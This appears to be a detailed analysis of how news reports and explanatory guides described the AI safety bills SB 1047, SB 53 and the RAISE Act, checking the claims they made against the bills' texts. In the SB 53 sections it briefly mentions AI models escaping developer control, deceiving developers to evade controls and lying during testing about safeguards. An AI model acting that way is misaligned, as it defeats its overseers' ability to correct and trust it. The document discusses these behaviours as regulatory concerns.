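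The guides and the press could complement each other. *In Support of SB 1047*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, sent his blog's readers to a basic explainer in TechCrunch, two articles in *Vox* by Kelsey Piper and colleagues, and Mowshowitz. Alexander had also credited Mowshowitz with changing his view in the spring. Aaronson and Alexander are both bloggers with large followings, so this is good evidence that the guides circulated among writers already interested in AI, but it is little evidence of their influence on newsrooms.

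### Reporters who wrote the rebuttals themselves

Hashim and Lovely wrote rebuttals of their own, so they didn't need a supporters' guide to persuade them. Lovely made the argument in *The Nation* before the Assembly vote, in *The American Prospect* on the day of the vote and in *Jacobin* after the veto. Readers of these magazines might never have seen a newsletter about AI. He didn't pretend to be neutral, and he opened his *Jacobin* article, *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024), by saying that the industry's pressure campaign "puts us all in danger".

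Lovely's article in the *Prospect* also reported how a misleading description of the bill had got into the press. Just before the Assembly voted, Politico's California newsletter carried a poll from the California Chamber of Commerce in which 46 per cent of respondents opposed SB 1047 and 28 per cent supported it. The Chamber had not at first published the full results. Lovely obtained the question, which was put to more than 1,000 Californians. According to the question, the bill would create a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed", and "small startup companies" might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they didn't carry out "orders from state bureaucrats".

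Wiener called the bill described in the Chamber's poll "a made-up bill no one is authoring", which was mostly fair, given the actual bill's cost threshold and non-binding guidance. But the pollster asked the question between 9 and 12 August, when the bill would still have created a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, though without the power to "determine" how companies developed models. Legislators had removed the Division by the time Politico's readers saw the poll.

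Lovely contrasted this with a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, that found 70 per cent support. A Democratic strategist told him that its question was much fairer. The poll's opening question, as Lovely printed it, mentioned safety tests and liability for catastrophic harm where a company had not taken "appropriate precautions", but not any cost of the bill or objection to it. The wording was closer to the bill than the Chamber's, but it also encouraged agreement. Alexander's figure of 62 per cent support, from a poll that both sides had helped to word, lies between the two. Politico told its readers that other polls had found very different results, but they could not judge why without seeing the questions.

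The *Prospect* later corrected a mistake that had made a16z look worse. An earlier version of the article had wrongly suggested that one of the firm's partners saw the poll data early.

### Corrections on podcasts

On a *Lawfare* podcast, host Rozenshtein said he had read SB 1047 as basically a ban on advanced open-source models, partly because anyone who downloads a model can train a kill switch out of it. He asked the others to tell him if he was being uncharitable. Ball, a guest and critic of the bill, replied that, "to be fair to the drafters", they had removed the kill switch for open-source models. "That is good. Good for them," Rozenshtein said.

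Ball's correction was slightly wrong. He said the original bill had applied the rule to open models, but even the February text had left out copies beyond the developer's control. Kevin Frazier, the other guest, added that anyone who spent over $10 million fine-tuning an open model would become a developer and need a shutdown capability too. He was right, but again only about copies the developer controlled. Ball then returned to his main objection, about open versions of more capable future models, which left the host with a better argument against the bill than the one Ball had corrected.

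Nobody on that episode had supported SB 1047, and Rozenshtein acknowledged that the conversation had "a bit of an AI safety-skeptical tenor". The Cognitive Revolution hosted both sides, with Ball and one of the bill's sponsors answering each other directly. Listeners could hear which claims held up against a reply, which they could not have learned from a news report with one quotation from each side.

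### How the kill-switch claim travelled

*Transformer* alleged that false claims had passed from a16z through Li and members of Congress and then into general circulation as fact. The claim that the shutdown rule would destroy open-source AI is the best one to trace, because most of its steps have dates:

- 2 August 2024: a16z's chief legal officer tells Wiener that the shutdown duty covers models outside the developer's control.
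- 6 August: Li (2024), in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, warns *Fortune*'s readers that the kill switch "will devastate the open-source community".
- 7 August: Lofgren sends Wiener her own objections.
- 9 August: CalChamber (2024) reprints Li's kill-switch argument alongside a summary of Lofgren's letter. At about the same time, heise online reports Li's warning in Germany.
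- 15 August: Lofgren and seven other House Democrats ask Newsom to veto the bill. Lovely, in *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, says their letter prominently cited Li.
- 16 August: Pelosi comes out against the bill and calls Li California's top AI academic.
- 19 August: Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) reports Pelosi's verdict that the bill is "well-intentioned but ill-informed".
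- 21 August: OpenAI asks for a veto, citing Pelosi and the representatives.
- 26 August: Brice writes in *Fortune* that Pelosi and her colleagues "side with" Li.

The later steps are well documented, since politicians cited Li and reporters then quoted the politicians. The evidence for the first step is weaker, because neither the dates nor a16z's stake in Li's company shows where she got the argument. She also put it differently. Ramaswamy complained about what a developer would have to control, while Li feared that programs people had downloaded "will be deleted".

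Li's criticism lost its reference to the kill switch as it spread. Brice quoted her on the harm to smaller developers but not on the shutdown rule. The libertarian magazine Reason quoted her warnings that SB 1047 would "shackle open-source development" and make developers "much more hesitant to write code", without mentioning the kill switch, which was her reason for both. That made her criticism harder to check, because readers were left with a famous scientist's general warning and no specific clause to look up in the bill.

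Lofgren's own objection to the bill's treatment of open models was also different. In the passage *Reason* quoted, she argued that companies would stop releasing them if the law held the original developer liable for other people's misuse. She and Representative Anna Eshoo wrote to the Assembly speaker on 19 August, and the House Science Committee Democrats' letter mentions neither Li nor a kill switch. It cites research papers and a public statement on openness organised by Mozilla, and credits the committee's own scientists, engineers and lawyers, who had attached a memo on the latest amendments. It adds that the committee had held fifteen hearings dealing with AI risks since 2019.

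The two representatives had reasons to emphasise their own expertise, and the letter they had signed four days earlier cited Li. But the second letter makes it hard to believe they were simply repeating a16z. They had also heard the supporters' favourite reply, that only a few large firms would have to comply, and objected that those firms could then influence the regulators.

In a newsletter post, *Dear Fei-Fei*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered Li's essay point by point and offered corrections, including on the kill switch. None of the August news reports in the table mentions his reply. *Fortune* eventually told readers about Li's business interests in its report on the veto, which noted that her start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million (Fortune, 2024). The report also said that Newsom wanted her to lead the group that would propose new rules.

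### Other places reporters could have found the corrections

Reporters who described a clause correctly may have had sources other than the newsletters. Wiener's July letter, posted by Safe Secure AI (2024), stated that "Good faith mistakes are not perjury". Mowshowitz had made the same point two months earlier, but The Markup explained the perjury clause right after reporting that Wiener disputed the jail claim, so Wiener's office is the more likely source.

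The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), the analysis for the June hearing, offered reporters another set of corrections under the phrase "To set the record straight". It said the bill created no licensing regime and required shutdown only for models that developers "themselves control". The Markup's story describes the committee's recommendation on whistleblowers and quotes a statement from its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, but it still got the thresholds wrong, although the committee had set them out correctly.

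The bill's sponsors also spoke to the press directly. Gandhi appears in Goldman's article and The Markup's, and he wrote a CalMatters commentary, *California shouldn’t buy Big Tech talking point that AI regulation will hurt*. In it, he said the bill applied only to companies "spending hundreds of millions" on advanced models, which made the $100 million threshold sound higher than it was. Teri Olle of Economic Security California, another sponsor, spoke to Lovely for *The Nation* and the *Prospect*.

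AI companies probably had more influence on coverage than any of these. Brice built much of the August article around OpenAI's letter of opposition and Anthropic's letter of qualified approval. Frazier complained on *Lawfare* about the "amount of oxygen and the amount of deference" that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had received. The investor Martin Casado told a *Fortune* conference in December 2024 that venture capitalists should have a voice but not drive the conversation, and that on SB 1047 "I was actually driving the conversation" (Brice, 2024, *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*). This is Casado's own view of his influence, though few people on the winning side would have had much reason to dispute it.

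Shared mistakes are better evidence of influence than shared facts, because people can read the same clause correctly without having read each other. Goldman's line about catastrophes came from Wiener, as the article said. The Cognitive Revolution made the same mistake as Mowshowitz about publishing test results, so his guide probably shaped that episode. None of the five ordinary news reports contains his distinctive errors, such as the federal perjury figures he used for a state crime. The reporters may have got their information elsewhere, or they may have read him and used only what was right.

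### SB 53 and the RAISE Act in the press

Reporters had fewer public misreadings to pass on in 2025. In September, *Transformer* wrote that opponents of SB 53 were complaining mostly in Wiener's office rather than in opinion articles. Their complaints had also shifted from jail and the ruin of small companies to paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. The newsletter quoted both Calvin, who had moved to Encode, and Ball, who had recently left the White House. Ball, whose own newsletter had been on the other side of the SB 1047 fight a year earlier, doubted that mandatory disclosures would do much for public trust in AI companies, but added, "That doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing." *Transformer* had to correct its report, which had wrongly said that SB 53 had already passed the Assembly.

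By then reporters were remembering SB 1047 mainly as a liability bill. Zeff (2025), in *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, wrote that it would have made companies liable for their systems' "potential harms". *Transformer*, which had defended the bill and accused its critics of lying, called liability for catastrophic harm its most controversial provision. Both summaries leave out that a developer would have been liable only if it had broken one of the bill's duties, usually by failing to take reasonable care. Casado had named developer liability as his main objection the previous December. On this point, the reporters followed the critics' description more closely than Mowshowitz's "transparency bill".

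Reporters covered the RAISE Act partly as an election story. TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores* reported, while the bill was waiting for Hochul's signature, that the super PAC planned to spend heavily against Bores's campaign for Congress. The article accurately described the bill's June text, including the ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm and penalties of up to $30 million. The legislature removed both provisions when it rewrote the act, so anyone relying on the article in 2026 would misunderstand the law.

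## 2025: annotated guides to SB 53

SB 53 required the largest AI developers to publish their own safety rules and follow them. It left out SB 1047's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk and its liability for harm. It mainly required developers to publish documents, report serious incidents to the state and not punish whistleblowers. Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from September 2025, said the bill created no new liability for harms caused by AI systems. According to the Carnegie Endowment, legislators elsewhere were moving toward a similar approach, partly because of the fight over SB 1047.

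At first, the bill only protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* recorded no timely opposition. The Senate passed the bill 37–0 in May, but that vote is poor evidence of support for the publication duties, because Wiener added them after Newsom's working group reported in June.

Mowshowitz had organised his 2024 guides around critics' accusations. Supporters had fewer accusations to answer in 2025, so they spent more time explaining the bill's clauses. But legislators cut the bill heavily in late summer, so the most detailed guide ended up describing provisions that no longer existed.

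### SB53.info and the "SB 53 FAQs"

SB53.info was a copy of the bill annotated with its political and scientific background. The site's creator kept the notes neutral but said separately that the bill would probably be good for California and the world. The same person wrote the "SB 53 FAQs" for policymakers, developers and worried citizens. Both guides cover the version of the bill that came out of the Assembly privacy committee in mid-July.

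Many of the FAQs dealt with fears left over from SB 1047. The answers correctly said that SB 53 created no new agency, required no kill switch and let only the Attorney General sue over missing documents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, confirmed that developers only had to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control. One answer overstated the protection for companies, claiming that a company could not be sued under the bill over a catastrophe as long as it was transparent. As the same answer had just explained, a company that openly ignored its own safety policy could still have been fined.

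The creator supported the bill on the grounds that nobody yet knew which precautions would make an advanced model safe. California can tell restaurants how cold to keep food, but it had no similar list of precautions for AI. If companies published what they were doing, legislators could judge it later with better evidence. The creator also admitted that most leading developers already had safety policies, so the bill would mainly let the state enforce them.

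One reader noticed that the launch announcement had left out the duty to disclose risks from models a company used only internally. Another feared that a duty to hire auditors from 2030 would discourage legislators from requiring audits sooner, when audits might still matter. The creator replied that Congress or another state could set an earlier date.

### The audits and other cuts

Legislators dropped SB 53's audit requirement at the end of August, Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported. SB53.info's creator had ranked it among the bill's four most important provisions. Every year from 2030, an independent auditor would have checked whether a developer was following its policy and whether the policy was clear enough to judge that. The committee had chosen 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow.

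The committee's analysis for 11 September, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the audits first among the provisions that legislators had cut or narrowed to satisfy opponents. By then, much of what the two guides explained was out of date.

| | July 2025 text | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue that triggers the full duties | Over $100m | Over $500m |
| Who can change which developers are covered | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |
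| Outside audit | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Published | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and outside assessors | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Ability to shut down a model | Developer discloses whether it has it | Not mentioned |
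| Largest fine | $10m | $1m per violation |

Even reports written at the time contained outdated or incorrect details. *Transformer* reported in early September that the bill would protect independent contractors, but the version dated 5 September left them out. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, written after Newsom signed the law, still gave the top fine as $10 million. It also said that companies' incident reports would become public, but the law exempts them from public records requests and gives the public only an anonymised yearly summary.

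### Who has to publish, and what

After Newsom signed the law, a writer who posts as tlevin summarised it in *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* and called it "a pretty great step". The post was mostly a careful paraphrase, with notes on what the last amendments had changed. In it, tlevin asked readers for corrections.

A company is a large frontier developer if it meets both the computation test and the $500 million revenue test, which counts its own and its affiliates' revenue in the previous calendar year. In the summer, when the bill's revenue threshold was lower, the FAQs named only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to meet both tests. *Transformer* gave Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as examples. Companies seldom say how much computation they use, so outsiders often have to guess who is covered. When the Department of Technology recommends changes to a definition, the law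 requires it to consider whether outsiders can verify the definition.

The final text also created the lower tier, for developers that pass 10^26 operations but have less revenue. They must file a short report on each new model, with details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. This made the FAQs' assurance that the bill applied only to large developers not quite accurate, although few start-ups could afford to train such a model.

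A large developer's frontier AI framework has to cover ten subjects, including:

- how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and what it does when a model reaches them
- how it uses outside assessors
- how it protects unreleased model weights from theft
- how it manages risks from models it uses internally, including models that get around oversight

The July version of the bill required developers to describe such matters "in specific detail". The signed law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, requires them to describe only how they "approach" these matters. Tlevin put "approaches" in quotation marks in both the short and the long summary. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* missed the distinction and told readers that a framework had to include the developer's capability thresholds. A company could probably comply by describing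 in general terms how it chooses them.

The law's most serious weakness is that it makes precise promises legally riskier than vague ones, because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework. The auditor's check on clarity would have encouraged precision, but legislators removed it along with the demand for specific detail. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) cited the working group's own report against the law, quoting its warning that "Transparency alone is insufficient".

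### Catastrophic risk and incident reports

Most of the duties depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
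- carrying out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight
- escaping the control of its developer or user

An incident that badly injured 60 people and killed nobody would count, although some summaries, including the committee's, mention only deaths. The early July text had set the threshold at 100, so legislators made the bill stricter on this point.

They narrowed the definition in other ways. The words "single incident" exclude the kind of harm Quintin Pope had worried about in 2024, the combined damage from thousands of ordinary internet crimes. The clause on cyberattacks changed more. In early July it covered a model that could "conduct or assist in" an attack, but the signed law covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight. A model that coached a human hacker through an attack on a power grid would apparently fall outside the definition,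 however much damage the attack did. Tlevin reported the new condition but didn't point out how much it excluded.

Developers have 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Tlevin's summary left out the 24-hour rule.

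Supporters also made the reporting duty sound broader than it had become. SB53.info's creator had used the theft of a leading model's weights to show why the state needed a reporting system. Under the signed law, a developer doesn't have to report such a theft unless somebody is hurt. Tlevin's long summary included this condition, but the short one left it out. Wiener's press release listed "model-enabled CBRN threats" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) among the reportable incidents, but the law requires developers to report these only if they cause actual harm. In 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* cited doubts that state laws would catch serious incidents at all.

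The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The developer must report this even if nobody is hurt, provided it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Wiener called this requirement a world first. His example was a model that lied during routine testing about how well its safeguards against bioweapons were working.

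### Who would catch a violation

*Transformer* wrote that without audits, enforcement was "more 'trust' than 'verify'", because a violation would probably come to light only if an insider spoke up. In *California's AI Transparency Law 'Best We Could Hope For' in Current Climate* (Munoz, 2025), Hamid Ekbia of Syracuse University likewise welcomed the law but objected that it put the burden on whistleblowers.

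The late amendments added to that burden. The new protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. California's general whistleblower law still protects an engineer on another team who reports a breach of SB 53. But it covers only reports of violations, and an AI company could create a serious danger without breaking any rule.

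*Transformer* noted that the law might have more effect than its fines suggest, because if a model causes harm, a victim's lawyers could use the industry's published frameworks to show what a reasonably careful developer does. SB 53 creates no liability for the harm, but it expressly preserves existing remedies.

One of tlevin's readers objected to the ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, arguing that companies would find it safer to say nothing. Tlevin answered that the law also required them to publish risk assessments. The reader replied that companies didn't have to discuss risk in interviews or blog posts, so they would still have an incentive to keep quiet there. Tlevin agreed, but thought the ban did more good than harm if companies had to publish enough detail elsewhere. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which should protect most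 honest interviews.

### Paperwork, a patchwork and Brussels

Opponents had less to attack in 2025, and some of their descriptions of SB 53 were accurate. An analyst for Chamber of Progress wrote that the bill "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm" (quoted in Albergotti, 2025, *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*). Wiener's office said something similar in the bill's favour, though the description overlooks the fines for breaking a framework. The complaint was odd because Chamber of Progress had also opposed SB 1047, which did attach penalties to harm.

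OpenAI warned that SB 53 could become the "CEQA of AI innovation". CEQA, California's 1970 environmental review law, began as a modest requirement and led to years of lawsuits over construction. The comparison is weak on enforcement, because opponents of a building project can often sue under CEQA, while only the Attorney General can seek fines under SB 53. It works better as a warning that legislators may later add to a small law. Anthropic endorsed the bill, arguing that it avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047 and would formalise what leading companies already did.

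The free-market Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warned that reports would turn into box-ticking, and objected that developers had to file risk summaries every quarter even when nothing had changed. The law is more flexible than that. It requires companies to submit summaries of any assessments they have made of their internal use, either every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that they choose.

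Many companies said they wanted one federal rule instead of a patchwork of state laws. The FAQs replied that similar bills in New York and Michigan contained most of the same duties, so complying with California's as well would cost little extra. This was only partly convincing, because each of the three bills defined a large developer differently, and New York's gave companies 72 hours to report an incident while California's gave them 15 days. New York later copied much of California's wording, though Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, found differences that could affect compliance. Anthropic also preferred a federal law, but wrote that AI progress "won’t wait for consensus in Washington".

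On 11 August, Chris Lehane of OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI developers or a safety agreement with a federal agency. *Transformer* described this as a free pass for companies that followed "looser" rules. That was misleading about the European code, which the FAQs said required more comprehensive frameworks than SB 53. The main difference was that the European rules let companies show their plans to regulators privately, while SB 53 would require companies to publish them. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, doubted OpenAI's interest in harmonizing regulation because it had never set out coherent principles for federal rules. The signed law contains a much narrower version of the idea. The Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal incident-reporting standard at least as strict as California's,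 but following the European code does not exempt a company from any of the law's requirements.

Project Liberty's *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported* (2025) reported that after Newsom signed the law, Collin McCune of a16z warned that it "risks squeezing out startups". Adam Billen of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, replied that state regulation need not hold back AI. The law's text gave McCune's warning little support, because its main duties and all its fines for failing to publish applied only to companies with revenue above $500 million.

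### A critic's reading of the September text

The most detailed critique, Out of Control's newsletter post *More on SB 53*, went through the bill's clauses much as supporters' guides did. Its author thought the costs outweighed the benefits, but conceded that the bill was "less onerous and problematic than SB 1047".

The author first asked what would happen if a stranger substantially modified an open model. Developers have to publish a new report when they release "a substantially modified version" of a model, and the bill didn't specify who must have modified it. But the duty applies to a developer that is "deploying" the new version, which means making it available to others. If a stranger modifies and releases a model, the original developer isn't deploying the new version. The extra sentence the author wanted would have been harmless but probably unnecessary.

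The next objection was that the whistleblower rules created a "layoff shield", because an employee facing dismissal could claim retaliation, show reasonable cause and get a court order that stayed in force during an appeal. The author didn't mention that such an order cannot stop a company from disciplining or dismissing someone for unrelated conduct. That exception may not help a company in a general round of layoffs, though, because those employees aren't dismissed for their conduct. Still, only the few employees who work on critical safety incidents could use the rule.

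The author also found the revenue threshold illogical, since a powerful model "doesn’t become safer because a lean startup trained it". In 2024 Mowshowitz had used nearly the same argument to defend SB 1047 against people who wanted to exempt smaller companies. The legislature more or less agreed, writing in its findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that another law may then be needed.

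A reader challenged the guide's claim that companies have no duties if they only fine-tune someone else's model. The law counts computation from "the original training run" as well as later fine-tuning. Suppose a bank with $1 billion in revenue uses 10^24 operations to fine-tune a model that took 5 × 10^26 to train. The bank has added only 0.2 per cent to the total, but it becomes a large frontier developer if the original training counts. The guide's reading is better, because the law defines a developer by the computing power that "the person has used". But the wording is loose, and SB 53 lacks a fine-tuning threshold like the one legislators spent the summer of 2024 working out for SB 1047.

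### What changed Dean Ball's mind

In February 2024, Ball accused California of trying to "strangle" AI. But on 21 August 2025, in Hyperdimensional's *What's up with the States?*, he called SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act "technically sophisticated", credited their drafters with "a measure of legislative restraint", and wrote that he believed all of this was "worthy of applause".

He liked that the bills regulated large companies and so posed little risk to start-ups, and that no official had to approve a safety plan. Developers would write their own rules and the state would enforce them, which he called "public regulation of private regulation". He also hoped the laws would give America a lighter alternative to the European code. His account of the RAISE Act was too generous by his own standards, since he didn't mention that its text at the time still banned releasing a model that posed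 an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Ball still had doubts. He thought later legislatures could easily turn these light rules into heavy ones, and he expected audits to decline into box-checking. "I don’t entirely see who these laws help, per se," he wrote. He also thought the clause on deceptive models would flood the state with reports, and suggested limiting it to deception that posed "a material risk". The final text added a similar condition, though legislators may not have taken it from him, since companies were asking for changes too.

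Most of the shift in Ball's position came from changes in the bill. After the 2024 veto he had said that publishing safety plans was a good idea, and SB 53 kept that part of SB 1047 while dropping the liability he had opposed. But his view of the danger had also changed. In 2024 he had argued that SB 1047 wrote science fiction into law. In 2025 he described the risks in the two bills as "believable enough" and said governments should take such risks seriously. He told Transformer that he was about 75 per cent confident SB 53 would be law by the end of September, and Newsom signed it on September 29.

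## 2025 and early 2026: the RAISE Act and its rewriting

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, while Californians were still negotiating SB 53. In the Assembly, Democrats backed the RAISE Act 95–0 and Republicans 24–22. In the Senate, Republicans backed it 21–0 and one Democrat voted against it. Governor Hochul then took six months to act on the bill, while both sides tried to influence her.

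Mowshowitz went through the five-page text soon after the vote in *RTFB*, whose title is a rude instruction to read the bill. He called it "centrally a transparency bill" and strongly supported it, though he thought it too weak on its own. The guide gives a good general picture, but several details don't match the bill, including some he had quoted correctly a few lines earlier.

### The guide against the June text

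The duties fell on a "large developer", one that had spent a total of over $100 million training frontier models. An ordinary frontier model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing. Mowshowitz, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, thought only xAI's Grok 3 had probably passed 10^26 operations. He got most of his other estimates from o3-pro, an OpenAI language model. Its forecast for 2029 was about six American developers training frontier models and about six more companies making expensive copies of them. The guide gives almost none of the reasoning behind these numbers, so readers could not check them.

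Mowshowitz wrote in his guide that critical harm required 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and also had to involve a weapon of mass destruction, an autonomous model or a crime. The New York State Legislature's text required the last two together. The model had to act with "no meaningful human intervention" and do something that would be a crime if a human did it. If hackers used a model's advice to attack a power grid themselves, the damage would have counted under Mowshowitz's description but not under the bill.

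He also made the bill look narrower than it was. He wrote that deploying a model meant giving outsiders access to it, but the bill's definition began with "to use a frontier model" and made exceptions only for training, development, evaluation and legal compliance. A company that kept a powerful model to itself and used it to trade shares would therefore have needed a safety protocol.

The bill required a protocol to describe a testing procedure in detail. Mowshowitz joked that Meta could comply by writing that it ran no tests and released its models anyway, though the attorney general might then sue. Such a document would not have counted as a protocol, so Meta would have broken the law by releasing the model.

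Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident after learning of it or having good reason to believe it had happened. Theft of a model's weights, unauthorised use and the failure of critical controls all qualified if they gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. Mowshowitz wrote a two-sentence sample report to show how light this duty was. It said that somebody had gained unauthorised access and that this made the company more worried about future unauthorised access. A report could be this short, but the sample doesn't mention the risk of critical harm that made an incident reportable. Assessing that risk within 72 hours could have taken far more effort than writing the report.

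Mowshowitz's only comment in the guide on the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk was that he agreed with it. He didn't discuss what the ban would mean for open models, although he had written about that problem at length in 2024.

Bores, the bill's sponsor, later described the ban as milder than it was. He wrote in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* that companies could not release models that "their own tests" found too dangerous. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gave the same account. The clause didn't mention a company's own tests, so a developer whose tests had missed an obvious danger could also have violated it.

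### Could distillation bring in small companies?

In knowledge distillation, a developer typically trains a smaller model to imitate a large model's answers to many questions. The smaller model can be nearly as good at a fraction of the cost. Without a rule for distilled models, a developer could have trained a frontier model, kept it on its own servers and sold only a distilled version that fell below the thresholds. The RAISE Act therefore counted a distilled model as a frontier model if it had "similar or equivalent capabilities" and cost more than $5 million in computing.

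Opponents focused on the $5 million clause. *Don't let the RAISE Act drive New York's innovators, researchers, and businesses*, from the AI Alliance coalition, said the act would regulate any developer that spent this much on a frontier model or a distilled one. *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, from American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by a16z, warned that the clause would cover "a broader swath of the ecosystem than the headline suggests".

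Both overlooked the definition of a large developer. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling one of OpenAI's biggest models would have made a frontier model, but it would have had no duties until it had spent $100 million on such models. It would have had to make 17 of them before the law applied. The clause mattered mostly to existing large developers that sold cheaper versions of their own models. Most of the six future distillers on o3-pro's list might never have qualified as large developers.

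### Start-ups, auditors and open models

Brianna January of Chamber of Progress called the bill "an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups". Mowshowitz answered that "exactly zero" of them would have to lift a finger. He was almost certainly right about the start-ups of June 2025, since the bill applied only to companies that had paid for one of the world's largest training runs. Leaving the state wouldn't have helped a covered company much, because the bill applied to any model "developed, deployed, or operating" even partly in New York. But he also called the claim "pure bad faith" without giving evidence that January knew it was wrong.

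American Innovators Network argued that the $100 million threshold counted all of a company's research spending over its whole life, and concluded, "So every startup will eventually be covered." It was right that the total had no time limit. But the June text counted only the cost of computing for frontier models' final training runs. A start-up that spent $20 million a year on non-frontier models for ten years would have added nothing to its total. The bill's March text had referred to computing "used in training a model", without the word "final", so the complaint about research would have been easier to defend then.

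Investors had objected to the March text in a letter of 29 May, published in Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025). Ron Conway, who had opposed SB 1047, also signed it. The investors warned that the bill required yearly outside audits when few people were qualified to carry them out. They read the bill correctly, and their worry was reasonable. They went too far in saying that auditors could "dictate product development", because an auditor would only have reported on compliance and could not have blocked a release. Their warning about individual open-source developers was wrong under any version of the bill, since those developers would never have reached the $100 million total.

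Legislators removed the audit requirement before the June vote, but in December, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) still listed a yearly audit among the act's requirements. The law firm's summary also included the $100 million test from June and the fines that Hochul had just negotiated, though no version of the bill contained all three.

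The trade group CCIA said the bill would take away the legal protections that developers use to manage the risk of misuse. The March text would have voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability onto its customers, but the June text had no such clause.

One of the June changes did make the bill harsher for smaller developers. The March text capped fines at 5 per cent of what a company had spent on computing for all its frontier models, and at 15 per cent for repeat violations. Legislators replaced these with flat maximums of $10 million and $30 million. The largest first fine rose from $5 million to $10 million for a company that had spent $100 million, but fell from $50 million to $10 million for one that had spent $1 billion. Jack Clark of Anthropic said after the vote that the bill could pose a risk to "smaller companies", according to TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill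 to prevent AI-fueled disasters*. The flat fines give that worry some basis, though only for companies large enough for the bill to cover.

Two days before the vote, the AI Alliance (2025) warned legislators of "a de facto ban on the release of large open source models", arguing that developers can't control what strangers do with a published model. The June text partly addressed this. Harm that another person inflicted counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in causing it, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented the harm. The alliance called such tests "untested", but courts have long used similar ones in negligence cases, though not for AI models. The last condition left developers of open models with the same problem as SB 1047, because a court might decide that withholding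 the weights was the only reasonable way to prevent the harm.

The alliance also said the bill had no exception for research and development or internal use. It was right about internal use, which Mowshowitz had got wrong, but the definition of deployment did exclude training, developing and evaluating models. On the same page, the alliance complained that the bill ignored dangerous models made by smaller developers. That is a fair criticism of a spending threshold, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the bill would cover anyone spending $5 million.

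Some opponents objected to the whole approach, so changing a definition would not have satisfied them. In a letter published by the R Street Institute (2025), Chamber of Progress and other groups asked legislators to target specific misuse of AI instead of regulating the underlying models.

### What the guide's readers noticed

A commenter on Mowshowitz's newsletter regretted that legislators had cut the bill's whistleblower protections, a change the guide doesn't mention. The March text had protected employees, contractors, unpaid advisers and corporate officers who reported an unreasonable risk, even if the company was breaking no law. According to the commenter, the protections were in the 3 June version but not in the 9 June version. Those dates also weaken Mowshowitz's response to complaints that the legislature had rushed. He dismissed them because the bill had been public for months,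 but the version that passed was three days old.

On LessWrong, where Mowshowitz also posted the guide, a reader correctly pointed out that a model had to pass both thresholds, so one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of $99 million would be exempt. Staying under the cost threshold would also become easier as computing got cheaper. SB 1047 had the same weakness, which Mowshowitz had criticised in 2024, but his new guide described the cost threshold without mentioning the problem.

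Another reader couldn't find the $5 million minimum for distilled models because the Senate website's download link led to an older version of the bill. That reader worried about a hedge fund that had spent $100 million on specialised models and then let an intern distil a large Llama model for a few hundred dollars. Even the older text would not have covered the fund, because its specialised models weren't frontier models and the intern's model cost far too little.

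### Hochul's proposal

In 2025, American Innovators Network signed lobbying contracts in New York worth more than $250,000. *Transformer* found that it also spent over $100,000 on online ads against the RAISE Act and other state bills, and that its Google ads about the act appeared more than six million times. Gounardes, the bill's Senate sponsor, said he hadn't seen such intense lobbying since his bill on children and social media two years earlier.

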